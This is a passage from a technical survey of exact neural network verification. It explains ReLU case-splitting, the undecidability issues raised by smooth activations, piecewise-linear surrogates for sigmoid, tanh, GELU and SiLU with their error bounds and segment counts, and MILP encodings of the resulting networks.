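# Piecewise-linear surrogates for smooth activations in exact neural network verification

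## Exact verification and why smooth activations break it

A neural network verifier is a program that attempts to prove that a network behaves as intended on every input in some region, not just the inputs someone has tried. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested its verifier on ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which small networks turn the distance, bearing and speed of a nearby plane into steering advice. Engineers had earlier run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but distance, bearing and speed vary continuously, so no finite number of simulations can cover every possible input.

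Exact verifiers exist for piecewise-linear networks, but many networks use smooth activations such as the sigmoid or GELU, for which no known algorithm is guaranteed to finish with the right answer. One workaround is to replace each smooth activation with a piecewise-linear surrogate and verify the resulting network. Whether this settles anything about the original network depends on which of the two is deployed.

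### Networks, properties and verifiers

A feedforward network is a chain of layers. Each layer receives a vector h, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and passes every component of the result through a fixed one-dimensional function g, the activation function:

z = W h + b, then h′ = g(z).

The components of z are the pre-activations, one per neuron. Each layer's z is an affine function (a linear map plus a constant) of the layer's input, so all the nonlinearity in the network comes from g. Without g, the whole network would be a single affine map, as Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*. In a classifier the last layer usually has no activation. Its outputs are the logits, one score per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score.

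A property requires the output f(x) to satisfy a condition P for every input x in a region X. Verifiers search for an x in X whose output violates P, and the property holds exactly when no such x exists. Much of the literature focuses on one property, local robustness. For an image x that the network correctly assigns to class c, let X be the box of all images x′ in which every pixel is within ε of its value in x. The network is locally robust at x if f(x′)_c > f(x′)_t for every x′ in X and every other class t. An x′ in X that violates this inequality for some t is an adversarial example. Henriksen and Lomuscio give the same definition of local robustness for boxes of any shape in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*.

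A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is exact, or complete, if it also settles every question given enough time, with either a proof or a real counterexample. Incomplete verifiers are still sound but sometimes answer "unknown". Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) explain in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that this usually happens because incomplete verifiers reason about a set larger than the set of outputs the network can produce, so a violation in the larger set may not correspond to any input. An exact verifier with a time limit can also leave questions open, but it can settle more of them if given more time.

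### Why case-splitting works for ReLU

The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It is piecewise linear, meaning that it is continuous and made of finitely many affine pieces. Its two pieces are 0 for negative z and z for positive z, and they meet at z = 0. A neuron is called inactive when its input z is negative and active when z is positive.

Any given input puts every neuron in one of these two phases. For a fixed list of phases, each ReLU is either the constant 0 or the identity, so the network is a composition of affine maps and computes f(x) = Tx + t, with one matrix T and one vector t, for all inputs with that list. These inputs form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, because each phase is a condition on the sign of a pre-activation, and every pre-activation is affine in x once the earlier phases are fixed. A network with n neurons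 has at most 2ⁿ lists of phases, so it has finitely many regions.

Huchette and colleagues illustrate the geometry with three ReLU neurons that take two inputs and have pre-activations 2.3x₁ − 1.9x₂ + 0.6, −0.9x₁ − 0.7x₂ + 4.8 and 3x₂ − 5. Each pre-activation is zero along a line, and the three lines divide the plane into seven regions, one fewer than the 2³ = 8 combinations of active and inactive neurons. The missing combination has all three neurons inactive. If the third neuron is inactive, x₂ is at most 5/3. If the first is also inactive, x₁ is below about 1.12. Within these bounds, the second pre-activation stays above 2.6, so the second neuron must be active.

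Linear programming can find contradictions of this sort mechanically. A linear program is a system of linear inequalities, often with a linear quantity to minimise, and standard algorithms decide whether it has a solution. For one list of phases, the verifier combines the constraints that define X, the sign condition for every neuron, the affine map to the outputs, and an inequality that represents a violation of P. If P can fail in several ways, each way gets its own program. Any solution includes an input x on which the network violates P, which running the network on x will confirm. If there is no solution, that region contains no counterexample. Because the regions cover all inputs and there are finitely many of them, the procedure always ends with either a counterexample or a proof that none exists.

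The number of cases is finite but can be far too large to enumerate. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so checking every combination of phases would mean solving 2³⁰⁰ linear programs. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, which leaves little hope of a method that is fast on every instance. In practice, the solver can skip most cases. A neuron whose pre-activation keeps one sign throughout X needs no split. If a partial list of phases already contradicts the constraints, the solver can discard every list that extends it. The verifier in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) prunes its search this way. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to fix the phases of all the others.

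Early attempts at exact verification produced proofs, counterexamples and timeouts. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead, which took just under eight hours of computing in total. Their solver took eleven hours to find a counterexample to another property, about which advice may follow an earlier "weak left", and ran out of time on a third. Ehlers proved in under two minutes that changing the interior pixels of a handwritten 3 by up to 8% of the intensity range could not make his network classify it as a 4, but at 12% the solver had no answer after four hours. Tjeng and colleagues verified much larger networks, with over 100,000 ReLUs. For one digit classifier, they resolved the whole test set at ε = 0.1, finding adversarial examples for 4.38% of the images and proving that the rest had none. These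 solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could invalidate their proofs. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error but conceded that this does not guarantee soundness.

The argument applies to other piecewise-linear activations as well as ReLU. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, puts it in logical terms. If every activation is piecewise linear with rational coefficients, the entire network can be described by a formula of linear real arithmetic whose length grows in proportion to the size of the network. Such a formula can add variables, compare them and multiply them by constants, but it cannot multiply them by each other. More pieces per neuron mean more cases, but the number of cases stays finite. This is why piecewise-linear surrogates for smooth activations are attractive.

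### What the curves change

The smooth activations that matter here are these:

| Function | Formula |
|---|---|
| sigmoid | σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) |
| tanh | tanh(z) = (exp(z) − exp(−z)) / (exp(z) + exp(−z)) |
| SiLU, or Swish | SiLU(z) = z · σ(z) |
| GELU | GELU(z) = z · Φ(z) = (z/2) · (1 + erf(z/√2)) |
| softmax | softmax(u)ᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(u₁) + … + exp(uₖ)) |

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and erf, the error function, is an integral of exp(−t²) that cannot be written in terms of ordinary exponentials. Unlike the other activations, softmax takes a whole vector u and returns a vector of probabilities, so each output depends on every input. It is often harmless at the end of a classifier because it preserves the order of the logits, and Ehlers left it out, reasoning that practitioners remove it before deployment. However, it cannot be removed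 from a transformer's attention layers.

None of these functions is linear on any interval, however short. The second derivative of the sigmoid is zero only at z = 0, and that of GELU only at z = ±√2. Splitting a ReLU at 0 therefore leaves two linear problems, while a sigmoid remains nonlinear on every piece no matter how many times it is split.

Splitting still helps, because a verifier can bound the curve between two straight lines, and the lines can be closer together on a shorter interval. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) extends case-splitting in this way to sigmoid, tanh and GELU networks and to vision transformers. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026), an existing verifier with improved bounds proved 56 of 72 robustness queries on digit classifiers with sigmoid, multiplication and softmax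 operations, twice as many as without the improvement. But the verifier is no longer guaranteed to reach an answer. Henriksen and Lomuscio's method, for example, is complete for ReLU networks but only sound for sigmoid and tanh.

The network f(x) = σ(x) + σ(−x), with one input and two sigmoid neurons, shows how the guarantee fails. Because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), the output is 1 for every x, so the property "f(x) ≥ 1 for all x between −1 and 1" is true. Suppose the verifier bounds each sigmoid from below by a straight line. Neither line can match its curve over a whole subinterval, so on every subinterval the two lines add up to less than 1 somewhere, and the proof fails. No subinterval contains a counterexample either, so the verifier keeps splitting forever. The corresponding ReLU identity, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, can be proved with just two cases, one for x ≥ 0 and one for x < 0.

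Splitting the region and searching for counterexamples can run forever only when the worst case lands exactly on the threshold, as in the toy example. If a property on a closed, bounded region holds with some margin, fine enough splitting will eventually prove it. If the property fails outright, a search can find a counterexample because there is a whole neighbourhood of them. But the verifier cannot detect an exact tie beforehand. A person would resolve it by spotting the algebraic identity, which leaves the question of whether any procedure can catch every coincidence of this kind.

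Whether an algorithm can exactly verify networks with some smooth activations depends on an old question in logic. Alfred Tarski showed that statements about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison are decidable, meaning that an algorithm can settle any of them. He then asked whether the same holds when the exponential function is added to the language, and the question has been open since the 1950s. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved that Tarski's question is equivalent to whether an algorithm can exactly verify every network whose activations are drawn from ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU. Their theorem does not cover GELU, which uses the error function, because that function lies outside the language.

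Logicians have only a conditional answer. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that the algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture is true. In the form they need, the conjecture is that if n real numbers are linearly independent over the rationals, then among those numbers and their n exponentials, at least n are algebraically independent. Roughly, this means that exponentials satisfy no accidental polynomial identities. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) gives a new proof of the Macintyre–Wilkie theorem, but it still assumes the conjecture. Part of *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (2026) also depends on it.

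Decidability can be proved if the network is restricted or the verifier is allowed a tolerance. *Verisig* (2018) proves that reachability is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions on the parameters. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) considers a version with a tolerance, in which the verifier must return "yes" if some output comes within δ of the forbidden set, must return "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away, and may return either answer in between. This tolerance removes the borderline cases that splitting cannot resolve. The resulting problem is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid, GELU and Swish, as exact verification is for ReLU.

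Deployed networks compute the sigmoid only approximately, in fixed- or floating-point arithmetic. They have finitely many possible inputs, so every question about them is decidable in principle. This helps little in practice. Wurm cites a result of Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verification in finite-width arithmetic is PSPACE-complete for bit-level specifications, and PSPACE is believed to be harder than NP.

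### Verifying a stand-in

The remaining option is to replace each smooth activation in the network with a piecewise-linear function that stays close to it. An exact verifier can handle the resulting network, called the surrogate. The idea is nearly as old as the verifiers. In the conclusion of his 2017 paper, Ehlers considered designers who want to train with exponential linear units, which equal z for positive z and exp(z) − 1 for negative z. He suggested that they could train an initial model with those units, approximate it linearly with ReLU nodes, and fine-tune it by further training, which would make the final model easier to verify. He did not test this, and remarked that practitioners did not commonly change an architecture in the middle of training.

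Surrogates have three uses, and the value of a proof depends on the use. A designer can train a network with the piecewise-linear activation and deploy it. The proof then applies directly to the deployed network, and the only possible drawback is that the network may be less accurate than a smooth one would have been. A designer can also convert a network already trained with a smooth activation, usually with some retraining, and deploy the converted version, as Ehlers proposes. The proof again applies directly to the deployed network, but the drawbacks are the retraining and any change the conversion makes to the network's behaviour.

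The third use keeps the smooth network deployed but verifies the surrogate in its place. Suppose an exact verifier proves that throughout some box the surrogate's logit for the correct class exceeds every other logit by at least 0.01. If the smooth network's logits can differ from the surrogate's by 0.02, the proof does not rule out an adversarial example for the smooth network. Spurious counterexamples are easier to catch, because one can run the smooth network on any counterexample the verifier returns and see whether the violation remains. A proof cannot be checked this way because it covers infinitely many inputs. Applying it to the smooth network requires a transfer argument, which is a bound showing that the two networks differ by too little anywhere in the region to use up the margin.

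## Piecewise-linear replacements and their approximation error

A transfer argument starts from the approximation error of each activation function, which is the largest gap between the smooth curve and its replacement over the pre-activations that can occur. The simplest replacements are fixed functions with two or three segments, such as ReLU in place of GELU. Fitting more segments to the curve can reduce the error. Neither approach makes a network piecewise linear if the network also multiplies or divides signals by one another, as several popular architectures do.

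### Fixed replacements

ReLU, GELU and SiLU all approach 0 on the far left and z on the far right, so ReLU is the natural stand-in for the other two. Since GELU(z) = zΦ(z), the gap is z − zΦ(z) = zΦ(−z) for positive z and −zΦ(z) for negative z. Writing t for |z| covers both cases, and SiLU works the same way:

ReLU(z) − GELU(z) = t Φ(−t)

ReLU(z) − SiLU(z) = t σ(−t) = t / (1 + exp(t))

Each gap is zero at t = 0, rises to a single peak and then decays. For SiLU, setting the derivative to zero gives exp(t)(t − 1) = 1, so the peak is at t ≈ 1.278, where the gap is exactly t − 1, or about 0.278. For GELU, the condition is Φ(−t) = tφ(t), where φ is the standard normal density, and the peak is about 0.170 at t ≈ 0.752. On the negative side, where ReLU is 0, the peak gap is the depth of each function's minimum below zero. The GELU gap is 0.00013 at |z| = 4, while the SiLU gap decays more slowly,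 to 0.072 at 4 and 0.0005 at 10.

ReLU lies on or above both curves everywhere, so shifting it down can reduce its largest error. For GELU, subtracting 0.085 from ReLU centres the error on zero and halves its largest magnitude. The next layer's biases can absorb the constant, so the shift adds no segments. The drawback is an error of 0.085 at large inputs, where plain ReLU is nearly exact.

Sigmoid and tanh saturate: as Hammad (2024), in *Deep Learning Activation Functions*, explains, their outputs barely respond to changes in a large input. Their usual replacements are therefore ramps with flat ends:

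hard-tanh(z) = max(−1, min(1, z))

hard-sigmoid(z) = max(0, min(1, z/6 + 1/2))

Hard-tanh matches the slope of tanh at the origin and becomes flat at ±1. Between 0 and 1, the gap between the two functions is z − tanh(z), which grows because its derivative is tanh²(z). Beyond 1, the gap is 1 − tanh(z), which shrinks. The gap therefore peaks at z = 1, where it is 1 − tanh(1) ≈ 0.238, and by symmetry at z = −1. By z = 3 it has fallen to about 0.005.

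The hard-sigmoid above turns flat at ±3. Its slope of 1/6 is shallower than the sigmoid's slope of 1/4 at the origin, so to the right of the origin the sigmoid rises above the ramp, and the gap grows until the two slopes match. They match where σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) = 1/6, which gives z = ln(2 + √3) ≈ 1.317 and a gap of 0.069. The gap at the corner is smaller, 1 − σ(3) ≈ 0.047, and shrinks toward zero beyond it. Some software uses a slope of 1/5 and clips at ±2.5, which moves the largest gap to the corner and raises it slightly, to 0.076. A ramp tangent to the sigmoid at the origin has to clip at ±2 and is off by up to 0.119, exactly half the hard-tanh gap, because σ(z) = (1 + tanh(z/2))/2.

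The gaps vanish for large inputs only in absolute terms. *Exact signal recovery from generative priors with sigmoid output activation* (2026) requires more, namely a piecewise-linear function whose changes match the sigmoid's to within a fixed fraction. No function with finitely many pieces can do this on the whole line, because its last piece has a constant slope while the sigmoid keeps flattening. For robustness proofs, the absolute gap is the relevant one because the margin between two logits is also absolute.

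### How many segments a given error needs

If f″ is roughly constant on an interval of width h, the chord joining the ends of the curve has a maximum error of about |f″|h²/8. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) works out the error for f(x) = ax². At a fraction s of the way along the interval, the chord and curve differ by ah²s(1 − s). The gap is largest at the midpoint, where its size is |a|h²/4, which equals |f″|h²/8 because f″ = 2a.

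The chord lies entirely on one side of the curve, so moving it halfway towards the curve halves the error. The line now misses by the same amount at both ends and, in the opposite direction, in the middle. Any other line would do worse at one of these three points, so the best error of one segment is

ε ≈ |f″| h² / 16.

Turned around, the widest segment that meets a target error ε has width h = 4√(ε/|f″(z)|). Segments must be short where the curve bends sharply and can be long where it is nearly straight. There are 1/h segments per unit of length, and adding them up along the line gives

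number of segments ≈ (1 / (4√ε)) ∫ √|f″(z)| dz.

Designers of arithmetic circuits also need this count. *On the number of segments needed in a piecewise linear approximation* (Frenzen, Sasao and Butler, 2010) studied how it depends on the interval and the error. For functions with three continuous derivatives, the formula becomes exact as ε shrinks to zero. It implies that doubling the number of segments divides the error by four, a gain of two bits of accuracy. The computations in *On the Algebraic Complexity of Optimal Polynomial Approximation Constants* (2026) agree with this. The best fit to √(1 + t²) had 4.3 bits of accuracy with one segment, 6.4 with two, 8.5 with four and 10.5 with eight.

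For the sigmoid, the integral over the whole line is about 2.40, so the segment count is roughly 0.6/√ε. The same calculation gives 0.71/√ε for GELU, 0.85/√ε for tanh and 0.94/√ε for SiLU. An error of 0.01 therefore takes about 6 segments for the sigmoid and 9 for SiLU, while an error of 0.001 takes about 19 and 30. The integrals are finite because all four functions quickly approach straight lines in both directions, so a fixed number of segments covers every input at a given error.

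The sigmoid estimate can be compared with the optimal fits in *Optimal Piecewise Linear Approximations for Sigmoid, Tanh, Probability Density and Cumulative Distribution* (Warwicker and Rebennack, 2026), which tabulates the smallest achievable error for sigmoid between −7 and 7. Its breakpoint counts include the two endpoints, so a fit with six breakpoints has five segments. On this shorter range, the constant in the formula drops from 0.60 to 0.57.

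| Segments | Smallest error | Error with evenly spaced breakpoints | Segments predicted from the smallest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0274 | 0.0568 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0.0108 | 0.0502 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 0.00357 | 0.0273 | 9.5 |
| 13 | 0.00177 | 0.0131 | 13.5 |
| 19 | 0.00085 | 0.0064 | 19.5 |

The formula overestimates the number of segments by about half a segment in every row. Most of the excess comes from the centre, where the sigmoid's curvature passes through zero and a single segment can cover a wider interval than the formula predicts.

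With 19 segments of equal width, the error is 0.0064, more than seven times the optimum. The chord formula gives nearly the same value, 0.0065, for a width of 14/19 and the sigmoid's peak curvature of 0.096. Shifting the chords would roughly halve the error, and the remaining factor of nearly four comes from placing segments on the flat tails.

### Fitting the lines and placing the breakpoints

Chebyshev's equioscillation theorem characterises the best straight-line fit to a curve over an interval. A polynomial of degree n has the smallest possible worst-case error exactly when its error reaches its maximum magnitude at n + 2 points with alternating signs, which means three points for a line. *On Polynomial Approximations for Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable ReLU Networks* (2020) uses the theorem in the opposite direction, to replace ReLU with polynomials.

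The Remez algorithm finds such a fit by iteration. It starts from a guess at the three points and solves three linear equations for the slope, the intercept and a common error of alternating sign. It then takes the places where this line is furthest from the curve as the new points, and repeats until they stop moving. The iteration is unnecessary on a stretch that bends only one way, because the shifted chord is already the best line there (Sasao, Nagayama and Butler, 2007, *Numerical Function Generators Using LUT Cascades*). Remez fitting matters for segments that straddle an inflection point, like the central segment of a sigmoid, and for pieces of higher degree.

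A greedy method chooses breakpoints by taking the longest segment that stays within the error tolerance and starting the next one where it ends. The verification method in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) does this with plain chords, doubling the trial length until the error is too large and then searching for the exact endpoint. Sasao and colleagues instead start with a single chord over the whole range and repeatedly split at the point of largest error. For the square root with an error of 2⁻⁷, their method needed 6 segments, compared with 32 segments of equal width. It does not always find the minimum number of segments, because it never moves a breakpoint after placing it.

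*Efficient continuous piecewise linear regression for linearising univariate non-linear functions* (Warwicker and Rebennack, 2024) gives an exact method for finding a replacement with the fewest segments. It samples points on the curve and shifts them up and down by the tolerance to form the walls of a tunnel. Any acceptable replacement is a path of connected straight lines through this tunnel. The algorithm computes how far a straight line can extend from the start without touching a wall, turns there, and repeats until a line can reach the end. A global optimiser then measures the error between the sampled points. If the error is too large, the algorithm adds samples and runs again.

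The optimal five-segment replacement for the sigmoid has interior breakpoints at about −2.887, −1.368, 1.370 and 2.891. As expected from the shifted-chord argument, the two left breakpoints lie about 0.011 below the curve and the two right ones about 0.011 above it. As a result, the replacement leaves the sigmoid's range, taking the values −0.0099 at z = −7 and 1.0099 at z = 7. A network that uses the output as a probability or a non-negative gate could behave oddly there. Holding the end values constant beyond ±7 keeps the error below 0.011 on the whole real line but adds two flat segments.

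Many published fits minimise an average error instead of the maximum error. *Flex-SFU* (2023), a hardware design, moves its breakpoints by gradient descent on the mean squared error. *DAPA* (2026) argues for weighting the error by where a network's inputs fall. Such weighting makes sense when the goal is accuracy on typical data, but a proof must also cover rare inputs.

In *Reducing Fine-Tuning Memory Overhead by Approximate and Memory-Sharing Backpropagation*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024) fit GELU with a four-segment sum of three shifted ReLUs by minimising the squared error. They use only the fit's derivative, to save memory during training, and keep GELU itself in the forward pass. The fit would be a poor replacement for GELU. Its coefficients give −0.156 at z = 0, where GELU is 0, so its largest error is barely smaller than plain ReLU's 0.170. The segment formula suggests that four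 well-placed segments could reduce the largest error to about 0.03.

Placing breakpoints by hand also loses accuracy. *PEANO-ViT* (2024) approximates GELU for a vision accelerator with seven segments, which meet at −3, −2.1, −0.75, 0, 0.5 and 3. If the breakpoints lie on the curve, the largest gap is about 0.048, near z = −0.36, compared with roughly 0.01 for seven optimal segments. Other hardware designs use more segments. *eMamba* (2025) uses 17 for SiLU between −7 and 7, and *NLI* (2026) uses 259 for each of GELU, SiLU and the exponential. A lookup table can easily store hundreds of segments, but an exact verifier may have to consider each one as a separate case.

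### Replacements that are not piecewise linear

Sums and compositions of piecewise-linear functions are piecewise linear, but products generally are not, because the product of two affine functions is quadratic. For this reason, several functions with "hard" or "ReLU" in their names are not piecewise linear.

Hard-swish replaces the sigmoid in SiLU with the hard-sigmoid, giving z · hard-sigmoid(z). It is 0 below −3, z above 3, and the parabola z(z + 3)/6 in between. Its largest gap from SiLU is 0.142, at z = ±3, about half of ReLU's. Hard-swish takes little compute, but its middle piece is still curved, and *NLI* includes it among the functions that need a piecewise-linear fit for exact verification. The fit takes about 0.87/√ε segments, compared with 0.94/√ε for SiLU, so converting a SiLU network to hard-swish first gains little.

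Squared ReLU, max(0, z)², is also quadratic, but unlike GELU it does not approach a straight line as z grows. Its second derivative is 2 for every positive z, so the number of segments grows with the range, at about 0.35b/√ε for inputs up to b and an error of ε. With b = 10 and ε = 0.01, it needs about 35 segments. Hardware papers also use "piecewise approximation" for fits with curved pieces. One SiLU fit in *Uni-SFU* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has eleven segments, two of them quadratic and three cubic.

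Replacing the activation in a gated unit with a piecewise-linear function does not make the unit piecewise linear, because the unit also multiplies two signals. SwiGLU, the gated unit in Meta's LLaMA language models, computes two affine functions a and b of the same input and outputs SiLU(a) · b. With ReLU in place of SiLU, the output is 0 when a is negative and ab when a is positive, and ab is quadratic in the input. The approximation error also depends on b and can reach 0.278 · |b|.

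The same happens in an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that carries a memory cell from one step to the next. The cell follows the rule

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ,

where sigmoid gates fₜ and iₜ control how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new candidate gₜ to add. Replacing the sigmoids with hard-sigmoids and the tanhs with hard-tanhs makes each factor piecewise linear. When a gate saturates at 0 or 1 its product is harmless, but for values in between it is a product of two varying signals. The next step multiplies the result again, so the degree of the polynomial can grow with the length of the sequence.

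A designer can approximate the products as well. Since xy = ((x + y)/2)² − ((x − y)/2)², it is enough to approximate two one-variable squares. For x and y between −1 and 1, approximating xy to within 0.01 takes about ten segments for each square. The alternative is to fit flat pieces directly to the surface xy, but the theory for functions of two variables is weaker. Exact methods for finding the fewest pieces exist for functions of one variable, but for two variables only in special cases, according to *On the Minimum Number of Linear Pieces Required to Approximate Nonlinear Functions* (Duguet, Ngueveu and Lamothe, 2026). The paper derives the first lower bounds for a standard set of 45 two-variable problems, which settled the minimum for 16 of them.

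Normalisation layers add a division. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's components and divides by their standard deviation, with a small constant under the square root. RMSNorm, the variant in LLaMA, skips the subtraction but still divides. Even for a vector with one component, RMSNorm computes z/√(z² + c), an S-shaped curve much like tanh. Replacing every activation in a LLaMA-style network with ReLU would therefore leave the gate products, the normalisation and the softmax attention nonlinear. Batch normalisation, by contrast, is an affine map after training, because its means and variances are then fixed. Softmax has a piecewise-linear alternative, sparsemax, but attention also multiplies the resulting weights by other signals.

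In the table below, "yes" assumes that every other operation in the network is already piecewise linear. The GELU and SiLU fits are estimates from the segment formula, while the sigmoid and tanh fits come from Warwicker and Rebennack's tables.

| Smooth function | Replacement | Largest gap | Segments | Whole network piecewise linear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | ReLU | 0.170 at ±0.752 | 2 | yes |
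| GELU | optimal fit | 0.01 | about 7 | yes |
| SiLU | ReLU | 0.278 at ±1.278 | 2 | yes |
| SiLU | optimal fit | 0.01 | about 9 | yes |
| SiLU | hard-swish | 0.142 at ±3 | 3, one of them quadratic | no |
| tanh | hard-tanh | 0.238 at ±1 | 3 | yes |
| tanh on [−4, 4] | optimal fit | 0.0228 | 5 | yes |
| sigmoid | hard-sigmoid, clipped at ±3 | 0.069 at ±1.317 | 3 | yes |
| sigmoid on [−7, 7] | optimal fit | 0.0108 | 5 | yes |
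| sigmoid on [−7, 7] | optimal fit | 0.00085 | 19 | yes |
| SwiGLU | ReLU in the gate | up to 0.278 times the other signal | 2 in the gate | no, a product remains |
| LSTM gates and tanhs | hard-sigmoid and hard-tanh | 0.069 and 0.238 before multiplication | 3 each | no, products remain |
| layer normalisation, RMSNorm | no standard one | not applicable | not applicable | no, a division remains |

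## How an exact solver handles the replacement, and what it costs

An exact verifier's running time on a piecewise-linear surrogate depends on the number of segments and on how the verifier represents them. Many exact verifiers use mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), a form of linear programming in which some variables must be whole numbers.

### Encoding one ReLU

Suppose the verifier knows that a neuron's pre-activation z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. It can describe the output y = max(0, z) with four inequalities and one binary variable a, which must be 0 or 1:

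y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u · a

y ≤ z − l · (1 − a)

The first two lines keep y on or above both pieces of the ReLU, and the last two force it to equal one of them. The binary variable a records whether the neuron is active. If a = 1, the fourth line becomes y ≤ z, so y = z, and the first line then rules out negative z. The third line becomes y ≤ u, which already holds. If a = 0, the third line becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and the second line rules out positive z. The fourth line becomes y ≤ z − l, which already holds because z is at least l.

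If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active, and the solver writes y = z with no binary variable. If u ≤ 0, it writes y = 0. The verifier therefore computes l and u for every neuron before it starts the search. The fastest method is interval arithmetic, which adds up the smallest values of the terms in the weighted sum to get l and the largest values to get u. This ignores any dependence between the inputs, so the bounds get looser from layer to layer. Solving a linear program for each bound takes longer but gives tighter bounds, and may show that more neurons have a fixed sign.

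To check robustness, the solver minimises the correct class's logit minus another class's logit over the region X. It first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. The last two inequalities then combine into

y ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l),

which is the straight line joining the ends of the ReLU's graph. The solver now allows any point in the triangle between this line and the graph. With l = −1 and u = 3, for example, it allows y = 3/4 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. If the minimum is positive even with this extra freedom, the property holds against that class. Otherwise the solver chooses a neuron, creates one subproblem with a = 0 and another with a = 1, and repeats. This is branch and bound. Tighter values of l and u speed it up in two ways, by removing binary variables and by shrinking the triangles that remain.

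### Writing any piecewise-linear activation with ReLUs

A solver that only accepts ReLU can still verify the other replacements. Let g be a continuous piecewise-linear function with breakpoints t₁ < … < tₘ, slope s₀ to the left of t₁, and slope sᵢ just to the right of tᵢ. Then

g(z) = g(t₁) + s₀(z − t₁) + Σᵢ (sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁) · ReLU(z − tᵢ).

To the left of t₁ every ReLU is zero, which leaves the first line. Each time z passes a breakpoint, one more ReLU becomes active and changes the slope by the right amount. A function with K segments therefore needs K − 1 ReLUs. Hard-tanh has slopes 0, 1 and 0, with breakpoints at −1 and 1, so

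hard-tanh(z) = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1.

At z = 0.5 this gives 1.5 − 0 − 1 = 0.5, and at z = 3 it gives 4 − 2 − 1 = 1. Similarly, the hard-sigmoid that clips at ±3 is (ReLU(z + 3) − ReLU(z − 3))/6. Each neuron becomes K − 1 ReLU neurons with the same weights and different biases. The coefficients are multiplied into the next layer's weights.

This conversion is exact, but it makes the solver's first bounds looser. Suppose z lies between −3 and 3 and the property is that hard-tanh(z) never exceeds 1.2. The triangle for ReLU(z + 1) reaches 8/3 at z = 1, where ReLU(z − 1) can be 0, so the linear program allows an output of 8/3 − 1 = 5/3. This exceeds 1.2, so the solver has to branch on the first ReLU. The output is at most −1 if that ReLU is inactive and at most 1 if it is active, so checking these two cases proves the property. One extra split takes little computation for a single neuron,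 but the looseness accumulates in a network with hundreds of them.

The ReLUs that represent one neuron also have many phase combinations that cannot occur. A 35-segment function becomes 34 ReLUs with 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) combinations, but only 35 are possible, one for each segment that z can lie in. A solver can rule out the others with constraints that make each ReLU inactive whenever the one before it is inactive. In the hard-tanh example, adding this constraint does not change the bound of 5/3.

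### Counting the cases

If each of N neurons has K segments, there are up to Kᴺ ways to choose a segment for every neuron. The table gives this number for 100 neurons, and the number of ReLU neurons that would have as many combinations. SiLU needs roughly 35 segments for an error of 0.0007. The last column gives the largest possible number of regions when all 100 neurons are in a single hidden layer and the network has five inputs, the same number as ACAS Xu.

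| Segments per neuron | Combinations for 100 neurons | ReLU neurons with as many combinations | Most regions with one hidden layer and five inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 100 | 7.9 × 10⁷ |
| 3 | 5.2 × 10⁴⁷ | 158 | 2.5 × 10⁹ |
| 35 | 2.6 × 10¹⁵⁴ | 513 | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ |

The numbers in the last column are much smaller because most combinations contradict each other, as in the example with three neurons and seven regions. In a first hidden layer, each breakpoint is a flat boundary in the input space, and the K − 1 boundaries of one neuron are parallel. With d inputs, the boundaries of all N neurons create at most Σᵢ C(N, i)(K − 1)ⁱ regions, where i runs from 0 to d and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons from N. When there are few inputs and many neurons, this maximum grows roughly as (K − 1)ᵈ. Going from 2 segments to 35 multiplies it by about 43 million, still far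 less than the increase in the raw number of combinations. Deeper layers can divide each region again.

A robustness query covers only a small part of the input space, so most neurons' pre-activations stay within a narrow range, but extra segments still make the solver's work harder. A ReLU neuron whose pre-activation stays between 0.3 and 1.5 is always active and needs no split. A 35-segment fit to SiLU has about six segments in the same range, so the solver may have to consider six cases instead of one.

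### Encoding all the segments together

A solver can avoid the loose bounds of the ReLU sum by encoding the whole activation at once. Let segment i run from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ and follow the line mᵢz + cᵢ, where the outermost t's are now the bounds l and u. The textbook encoding gives each segment a binary variable δᵢ and its own copy zᵢ of the pre-activation:

δ₁ + … + δ_K = 1

tᵢ₋₁ δᵢ ≤ zᵢ ≤ tᵢ δᵢ for each i

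z = z₁ + … + z_K

y = Σᵢ (mᵢ zᵢ + cᵢ δᵢ)

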